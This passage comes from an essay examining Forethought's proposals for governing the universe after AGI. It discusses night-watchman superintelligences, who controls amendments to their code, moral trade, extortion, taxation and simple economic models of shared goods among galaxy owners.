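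*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* cites the US Constitution as grounds for optimism that rival powers could agree on such a list, since the American states agreed on it despite being divided over the slave trade. But their compromise prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment that would have allowed a ban sooner. A code for nightwatchmen written by the same delegates would probably have protected slavery across the universe.

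The same plan gives a good reason to distrust early agreements about space. In its example, England gives the other great powers all of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. According to the plan, nobody today should honour this treaty, because the signatories didn't speak for later people and had no idea how much they were giving up. Both objections would apply to anyone who wrote a permanent code for space in the next few decades.

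One remedy is to make the code expire. In another essay, Forethought recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary. An expiry date is harder to use at a distance, because the replacement might arrive late or not at all, leaving a colony with either the old code or none. It would be easier to find mistakes near home first. A reader of the nightwatchman essay proposed multiplying everyone's resources by ten, seeing what went wrong, and only then multiplying by ten again. Getting from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's entire output would take about 13 such steps, and each would give people a chance to find flaws in the rules while everyone was still close enough to fix them.

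Another objection is that some people would value the future less if it contained any nightwatchmen, because they care about privacy or self-rule. Forethought accepts this. A nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it, and might need to monitor every large industrial facility. But it could enforce some rules much less strictly than others. For example, it could be lax about galactic taxes, since nothing terrible happens if a few people don't pay.

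Forethought also points out that nightwatchmen could be temporary. On some plausible theories of cosmology, most people who ever live will live after the galaxies have lost contact with one another. If the nightwatchmen switched themselves off at that point, only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. That is good for privacy, but most of a cruel owner's victims would also be born after the shutdown, and Forethought admits that temporary nightwatchmen would do nothing to prevent mass suffering.

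Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with this much surveillance, since a system for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. It thinks people will probably learn to build AI systems that provably do only one specified job. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

### A nightwatchman that leaves the owner in charge

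A narrow code limits the nightwatchman's power to harm the inhabitants, but also its power to protect them. Forethought's code requires everyone to respect property rights, not destroy the universe and not create astronomical suffering. Otherwise, the inhabitants may govern themselves as they wish. In the religious founder's galaxies, the founder's agents could still decide what the believers do all day and what they may read, punish anyone who doubted the creed, and refuse to let them leave.

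The rule about property might even strengthen the founder's position. *AI 2040*'s supplement proposes that nightwatchmen stop colonies from seizing others' resources. If the rule also applied inside a colony, believers who tried to take over the computers they lived on would face an unbeatable superintelligence. They would have less power to resist than the settlers of New Jersey, who could riot.

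So a nightwatchman in every system doesn't by itself separate wealth from government. When that separation worked on Earth, an outside authority could hear residents' complaints and overrule the owner. A nightwatchman could do the same only if any inhabitant could contact it without the owner's permission and it could overrule the owner's agents. It would also have to protect inhabitants' right to leave. It would probably need a say in how owners design minds too, because owners could otherwise create people who are unable to want to complain.

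An enforcer with all these powers is a government, and it has to be present in every inhabited system because help from anywhere else would come too late. The other ways of keeping an owner from ruling also seem to require a local government. An owner could give the settlers their own computers, weapons and parliament, but the settlers would then be that government. If the owner's agents might take these things back, something in the system would have to stop them. Uninhabited galaxies, such as a nature reserve or a very large work of art, are exceptions because they need only the rules that protect outsiders.

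Forethought's support depends on a narrow remit, but the plan needs a fairly broad one to separate wealth from government. These requirements aren't strictly incompatible, since a long list of duties can also be precise. But "don't create astronomical suffering" is already hard to define, and "don't rule your settlers unfairly" is much harder. A guarantee that an AI will follow its code exactly is less useful if nobody knows exactly what the code requires.

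The most promising compromise is probably to divide the work between the nightwatchman and a local court. The nightwatchman would keep the peace, ensure that anyone who wanted to leave could do so, and protect the court from the owner. The court would handle everything that requires judgement, and it could correct its mistakes without anyone reprogramming a superintelligence. The plan for Earth similarly has one system decide what to do, another check that the decision is within its powers, and another carry it out. But somebody would still have to appoint the judges, and if the founder designed all the candidates, an independent court might never rule against the founder.

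### Who may change the code

Political influence on Earth does little to a distant owner unless there are nightwatchmen. If there are, whoever can amend the code commands an unbeatable force in every system that updates can reach. Control of amendments would be the most valuable political power anyone has ever had, and Forethought leaves open who should vote on them.

Votes could be proportional to holdings, as they are among shareholders. When Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964, its members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member, Comsat, started with 61% of the votes, more than enough to block any proposal. The founding agreements were temporary, and the ones that replaced them in 1973 limited any single member of the board to 40% of the votes and gave every government an equal vote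 in a separate assembly.

Giving galaxy owners votes in proportion to their holdings would completely undo the separation between ownership and control over the future. Together, the owners would have all the votes on what they may do to the inhabitants of their shares. They could shrink the list of prohibitions, abolish the right of exit or make every owner the lawful ruler of their own share. Intelsat's members could renegotiate because they were all on one planet and most of them had armies, courts and money that didn't depend on Comsat. The inhabitants of a private galaxy might have none of these advantages.

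Giving every mind one vote sounds like the opposite, but it leads back to wealth, because owners can create voters and creating them takes energy. Suppose an owner has a fraction s of all energy and uses a fraction f of it to run voters, while everyone else uses a fraction g of theirs. If all voters need the same amount of power and vote as their creators intend, the owner's share of the vote is

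sf / (sf + (1 − s)g).

If every owner uses the same fraction of their share for voters, f and g cancel out and the owner's share of the vote is s, the same as if votes followed holdings. But if the religious founder, who owns 1% of everything, fills the whole share with believers while other owners use only 0.5% of theirs for voters, the founder gets 67% of the vote. The rule would therefore give control of the nightwatchmen to whichever owner was most willing to create supporters.

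The plan for Earth would instead require a consensus of the world's major powers, without naming them, so that the United States and China wouldn't keep a veto long after they had ceased to matter. That is sensible on Earth, but in a universe of private shares the major powers are the largest owners, and each of them could veto any limit on what owners may do. The plan also suggests settling unclear cases by working out a fair bargain between the powers, in proportion to how much power each has, so wealth would also affect how the rules are interpreted. One commenter noticed that if nobody can go to war, the outcome of a negotiation depends on what each side gets when talks fail, and there is no obvious answer for stars that nobody owns yet. Whoever writes that default into the code would largely decide how the universe is divided.

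Wealth will give people political power if they can use it to create more voters. Dividing each person's vote among the minds they create would prevent this, but if a founder created a billion believers, they would share a single vote and have almost no say in the laws that protect them from the founder.

Their basic protections therefore shouldn't depend on votes. Germany's 1949 constitution bars any amendment to the principle of human dignity, and a code for nightwatchmen could do the same for the bans on torture and slavery and for the right to leave. This is also lock-in, and the American clause on the slave trade shows the danger. Unlike that clause, which protected people who harmed others, these rules would protect the potential victims. A badly drafted protection could still do damage forever, so it would be wise to make only a few of them permanent and let the electorate change the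 rest.

Distance makes permanent protections more important. In the outer seven-eighths of the region that probes could settle, colonists could still receive amendments that Earth sent early enough, but their votes would never reach Earth.

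## Trade and taxation between owners with different values

Owners are limited by common rules, but they can also limit one another by agreement. An owner who dislikes what happens in a neighbour's galaxies can offer to pay for a change. If such deals were common, knowing who owned a galaxy might not help you much in predicting what went on there.

### What owners can sell one another

*Moral trade* is an exchange that makes the world better according to the moral views of the people who make it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved. A moral trade can also involve money. For example, someone who hates to see caged birds can buy one and let it go.

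In the same essay's division, mentioned earlier, the majority keeps the Milky Way and a small group of utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, takes every other galaxy. The utilitarians might be able to buy those galaxies even if they began with few claims, because the majority would hardly value them.

A swap like this doesn't loosen the link between owning a galaxy and deciding what it is for, since both go to the utilitarians.

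An owner who sells a promise, by contrast, keeps the galaxy but gives up some control over what happens in it. Forethought points out that even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority who care a great deal could pay owners to treat those minds well, as long as the owners give up little by doing so. The religious founder's neighbours might offer a thousand galaxies in return for letting the believers read what they like. If the founder accepted, and a nightwatchman in each system enforced the bargain, the neighbours would have helped decide what happened in galaxies they didn't own.

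But only people with something to offer can bargain, and the believers own nothing, so the neighbours would be buying what they themselves want for the believers. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* gives a hopeful account of large-scale voluntary bargaining, but states that each party typically gains in proportion to what it had at the start. Contracts can therefore spread decisions about a galaxy among several owners, but the largest owners have the most to spend, and anyone who owns nothing has no part in them.

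### When everyone wants every galaxy

The utilitarians gave up little for their galaxies because the majority gained little from more resources once it had enough. Two owners who both value every additional galaxy equally, whether near or distant, cannot make such a trade.

They could still look for a hybrid good, a way of using a galaxy that satisfies both of them. Suppose one owner cares about bliss and another about freedom, and each has a galaxy. The first could make a blissful society somewhat freer, and the second could make a free society somewhat happier. More generally, let n owners have equal shares, and count what each gets alone as 1. If they all switch to a hybrid that is a fraction h as good, by each owner's lights, as that owner's favourite use, each of them gets

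n × h.

With two owners, switching is worthwhile only if h is more than a half, and even a perfect hybrid just doubles what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require at least a hundred owners with different values to find a single use that was nearly ideal for all of them.

Such uses probably become rarer as technology improves. Today almost every theory of wellbeing favours curing diseases, so people with different theories can agree on a lot. Forethought expects this agreement to end once people can design lives to fit one theory exactly. A life designed for maximum pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, a poor result for someone who thinks satisfying preferences is what matters.

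Having similar values doesn't always make trade easier. Two people who both want a galaxy devoted to worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because a galaxy of temples might have room for forests, but no religious service is likely to suit both gods.

### Threats made with one's own property

In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

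An owner can extort others without weapons or access to their property. For example, the owner of a galaxy behind perfect defences could threaten to fill it with suffering unless other owners handed over some of their resources. Control over one share can therefore become power over other shares even if nobody can conquer anybody, as long as the victims care about what happens beyond their own borders. Such threats wouldn't work on owners who care only about themselves.

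A small number of threats carried out could outweigh everything that trade achieves. Suppose owners spend a fraction t of all resources on carrying out threats, and that each unit spent this way is k times as bad as a unit of ordinary use is good. The value of the whole is then

(1 − t) − kt = 1 − (1 + k)t.

If k is 99, spending 1% of resources on threats cancels all the good done with the other 99%. If trade had doubled the value of everything else, cancelling it would take about 2%. Forethought gives several reasons why k might be large. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness, others limit how good the world can be but not how bad, and some bad things may take fewer resources to make than anything good enough to compensate for them.

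Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who give in lose resources to those willing to make threats. That seems a bad way to choose who decides how galaxies are used. In March 2026, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* gave war, threats and wasteful races as reasons to prefer one superintelligence, built jointly by the United States and China, to continued rivalry in space.

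A law against threats would have to distinguish them from offers, which is hard because the payment looks the same in both cases. When neighbours pay the founder to lift a ban on books, the payment is a trade if the founder would have banned books even if nobody else had cared, and a ransom if the founder imposed the ban in order to be paid. A nightwatchman that prevented astronomical suffering would at least remove the worst threats without having to determine anyone's motives.

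### Goods that everyone wants a little

Owners with linear wants can gain far more from one another if they share some values. A *moral public good* is something many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to extreme poverty or factory farming. Milton Friedman described the problem with such goods in a 1962 passage that Forethought quotes. The sight of poverty distressed him and he benefited from its relief, but he benefited just as much if somebody else paid for it.

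The term comes from Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods*, which describes a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself roughly as much as about all the peasants combined. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving the coin away is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. But if every noble gave a coin, the peasants would receive a thousand coins, which would be worth ten times as much to each noble as the one he gave up.

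Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* applies this to space. A million people own a distant galaxy each. They can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, perhaps civilisations of flourishing people. They value both linearly, but value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good. If c is the number of galaxies an owner fills with copies and g is the number that all the owners together devote to the shared good, each owner's utility is

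u = c + 0.001g.

An owner acting alone makes copies and gets 1. If all the owners switch to the shared good, g is a million and each gets 1,000. Although the owners are selfish, each would be a thousand times better off, by their own standards, in a universe with none of their copies.

In a second version, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and each values copies of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good. They also want ordinary comforts, which level off. Forethought uses

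u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what a person spends on comforts, y is what they spend on copies, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who owns the $100 trillion | Comforts | Copies | The shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | All the rest | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

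Another dollar spent on comforts adds 1/(2√x) to utility, where x is the amount already spent on them. At $400 this falls to 0.025, which is what a dollar spent on copies adds, so someone acting alone spends $400 on comforts and the rest on copies. If everybody acts together, other people give almost 10 billion dollars to the shared good for each dollar a person gives, and together these dollars add 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person's utility. This is more than a dollar spent on copies adds, and more than a dollar spent on comforts adds once x passes $100.

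The gain is much smaller than in the first version. A person with $10,000 gets 260 units of utility acting separately and 505 acting together, which is less than twice as much. With fewer than five billion people, nobody would want to fund the shared good.

Both versions give everyone the same amount, but owners of galaxies probably won't have equal shares. Suppose an owner holds a fraction s of all resources and values each unit spent on the shared good m times as much as a unit spent on their own aims. If everyone keeps what they have, the outcome is worth s to this owner. If everyone gives everything to the shared good, it is worth m. The owner therefore gains only if m is greater than s, and the same is true of a tax that takes an equal fraction of every share, whatever the rate.

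If m is one in a thousand, someone with one ten-billionth of the universe gains ten-millionfold from a full switch. The owner with $500 billion, who might hold just under 0.1%, gains about 8%. The founder, with 1%, loses 90%. Buying up other people's tickets would therefore create owners with a reason to vote against any shared project.

Forethought describes a reason why even a sole owner might choose the shared good, called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If reality contains vast numbers of civilisations, many decision-makers in them may think much as the owner does, so the owner's choice is evidence about theirs. Spending a dollar on copies of oneself suggests that the others will spend theirs on copies of themselves, which are useless to the owner, while spending it on something they all value suggests that the others will do so too. This would solve the problem without a tax,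 but only for owners who accept an unusual theory of rational choice and think that enough distant strangers reason as they do.

### Why owners might not pay voluntarily

In the example with a million owners, each gets 1,000 if they all contribute. An owner who secretly goes back to making copies gets 999.999 from everybody else's galaxies plus 1 from their own, or 1,000.999. This is a *free-rider problem*, because each owner does slightly better by defecting, whatever the others do, but if they all defect, each gets only 1.

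The obvious remedy is an *assurance contract*, in which people promise to pay only if enough others sign. One stubborn or confused person can block a contract that requires every signature, but if it requires only 90%, people may not sign because they hope it will succeed without them.

Forethought calculates how this might turn out for 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own aims. In equilibrium, where signing and not signing are equally attractive, each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract has a one in three chance of reaching 90%. With 100 million people who value the good 0.1% as much as their own aims, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, the chance drops to 0.001%, although a successful contract would still give every signatory about $900 of value for each $1 they paid.

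Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. *Dominant assurance contracts* add a bonus that signers receive if the contract fails. According to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, projects succeeded most often when the bonus went only to early contributors. The bonuses came due about a third of the time, although in theory they never should. Forethought doubts that the bonuses solve the basic problem, because people free-ride in the hope that the contract will succeed, and the bonus matters only if it fails.

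Advanced technology could make free-riding easier. If owners expect to be offered a contract to fund a shared good, they might edit their own minds to stop caring about it. The organiser would then leave them out, since they would refuse to pay, and others would fund what they used to want. The organiser could announce in advance that everyone who had ever cared must sign, but owners might edit themselves before the announcement. Forethought suspects that this problem has no solution.

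It is more tentative about contracts with several rounds, in which people can see who paid last time. Those might work well in the solar system, but between the Milky Way and Andromeda each round would take millions of years, so owners would need to settle most of their bargains before they left.

For these reasons Forethought prefers taxation, though it acknowledges that taxes make people pay for things they don't value. The nightwatchmen could collect the tax. Forethought wants power to be widely distributed, but under one government, or a few, that can tax everybody. It therefore opposes both dictatorship and a libertarian future in which millions of owners have total control of their own resources.

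### Preferences that break the result

The case for many owners and a tax fails if people's values converge completely, because they would fund the same things anyway. It also fails if their values have nothing in common.

It also fails if people devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods whatever the price. Acting together makes the shared good billions of times cheaper for each person, but these people still wouldn't spend a larger fraction on it. Forethought thinks this describes people today fairly well, since they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought.

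A dictator can even be preferable when people's personal wants level off. Suppose each person values one unit of resources for themselves at 1, has no use for a second, and values each unit spent on the shared good at 0.0005. If one person owns 10,000 units, they keep one and 9,999 go to the shared good. If a thousand people own ten units each, each keeps one and only 9,000 go to the shared good. Coordination doesn't help, because if all thousand gave up their last unit too, each would gain only 0.5 and lose 1.

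For some gentler utility curves, such as the square root, many owners acting together fund more of the shared good than a dictator would, but many owners acting separately fund less than the dictator. If people's wants follow such a curve, giving everyone a galaxy and leaving them alone would be the worst of these three arrangements for producing anything they all value.

The shared good might also be one that only some people value. In one of Forethought's examples, nationalists make up a tenth of a population of 10 billion, and they value their nation's glory a hundred times as much as the good everyone shares, so they do ten times better by pooling resources with one another than with everyone. People might also agree on something worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

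### Who bids for the distant galaxies

All these models assume that many owners want distant galaxies. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers what would happen if most people didn't, using an auction with three kinds of bidder. *Easygoers* have saturating wants and bid for the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. *Bodhisattvas* are altruists who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. *Rivals* have linear wants that can't be satisfied with the same resources, such as filling space with copies of themselves or keeping it untouched.

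Easygoers drive up prices near home and leave the rest cheap, so altruists and rivals divide almost the whole universe. If B is the number of altruists and R the number of rivals, and they all have the same resources on average, the future achieves

B / (R + B)

of its possible value. This assumes that the altruists are right about what is valuable and that value is linear in resources.

If one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected result depends on how many people can bid. A single owner chosen at random would on average achieve 0.01% of what was possible, because that person would almost certainly be an easygoer. A thousand owners would on average achieve about 9%, 10,000 about 43%, and 100,000 very nearly 50%. More owners wouldn't raise the average further.

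These rates are guesses, and Forethought puts altruists of the right kind anywhere from one in four people to one in a million. It also considers "destroyers", who might ruin everything if a single owner had the power to. Because of them, adding owners eventually does more harm than good. Its best estimate from all these models is that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be ideal, though it suspects that the true number is higher. One reason is that the models treat powerholders as a random sample of living people, but members of a group that seizes power are much more alike than a random sample would be. They may also be worse people. MacAskill told Robert Wiblin in a February 2026 interview that those who have held total power include Stalin, Hitler and Mao.

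The auction shows how few people might decide what the universe contains. Among eight billion bidders, about 800,000 altruists and 800,000 rivals, together 0.02% of the population, would own nearly everything. Everyone else would have the lives they wanted near Earth but no say over the rest of the universe, except through taxes or common rules.

The assumption of equal resources also matters a great deal. If everyone had the average wealth except one rival with $500 billion, about seven million times as much, the altruists' share would fall from a half to about 9%. That rival might want only more copies of themselves, and every galaxy used to make them could legally count as private consumption.

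### Whether a taxed share is still private

In all these models, ownership can stay the same while the contents of the universe change completely. A million private galaxies could be filled with copies of their owners or with flourishing civilisations, depending on whether somebody can tax the owners. With enough large owners, even those who care somewhat about the shared good may prefer to keep their copies.

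A libertarian can reply that such a tax takes back the control that the share was meant to give. If voters can decide what half of a galaxy is used for, the titleholder owns only the other half. Nozick similarly argued that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, because it makes other people part-owners of the worker.

That is correct, and it is even clearer in space than on Earth. Owners can't send most of a distant galaxy's energy home, so they would have to pay the tax in kind, by using some of the galaxy's stars for the shared good on site. A 50% tax on the founder's 200 million galaxies would leave the founder in control of 100 million, the same as if the public had kept the other half from the beginning. Taken literally, the example with a million owners supports a 100% tax, which would leave the owners with legal title to their resources but no say in how they are used.

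Nozick's argument is about work, so it doesn't cover the galaxies themselves, which nobody made. A public that hands them out can keep part of each one, as Charles II kept a fifth of Pennsylvania's gold and silver, and an owner who accepts a share on those terms has lost nothing. Owners could more fairly complain about a tax that voters introduced after the probes had left.

Objecting to the tax is also hard to reconcile with the view that the share is only wealth. An owner who needs only a gigawatt of power to satisfy every want could pay 99% of a galaxy in tax and live just as comfortably. If that owner still objects, it is because they valued the share for the control it gave them. An owner who wants a very long life has a stronger objection, because the tax would shorten that life.

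Christiano thinks libertarians are wrong to say donations can help the poor as well as taxes do, because coercion gets everyone to contribute. If all the nobles in a kingdom would prefer that they all pay, forcing them to pay gives them what they want. He thinks this supports redistribution of perhaps 30% to 70%, well short of making everyone equal, and he accepts that entirely selfish people would lose a little. One reader doubted that many people are charitable enough to vote for redistribution but not to give anything themselves. That doubt is reasonable if people do devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods regardless of price.

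Christiano's argument is also weakest for the largest owners. An owner loses from the tax if their share of the universe is greater than the weight they give the shared good, so nobody can justify the tax to the founder by saying it serves the founder's own values. The case for taxing the founder has to rest on what other people are owed, or on the founder's title depending on other people's willingness to respect it. If votes were allocated in proportion to holdings, the owners who would lose the most from the tax would also have the most power to block it.

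If everybody had one vote, the tax would give the majority a lot of control over what the universe contains, and the majority might use it badly. Forethought warns that voters could ban things that they barely notice but a minority values highly. A tax restricts minorities less than a ban does, because it takes only part of each share.

The tax does little for the believers, though. After paying half, the founder would still have 100 million galaxies, ample room for a billion minds, and would keep the same authority over those minds. The believers would gain more if the tax paid for independent courts in those galaxies than if it paid for happy lives for other people elsewhere.
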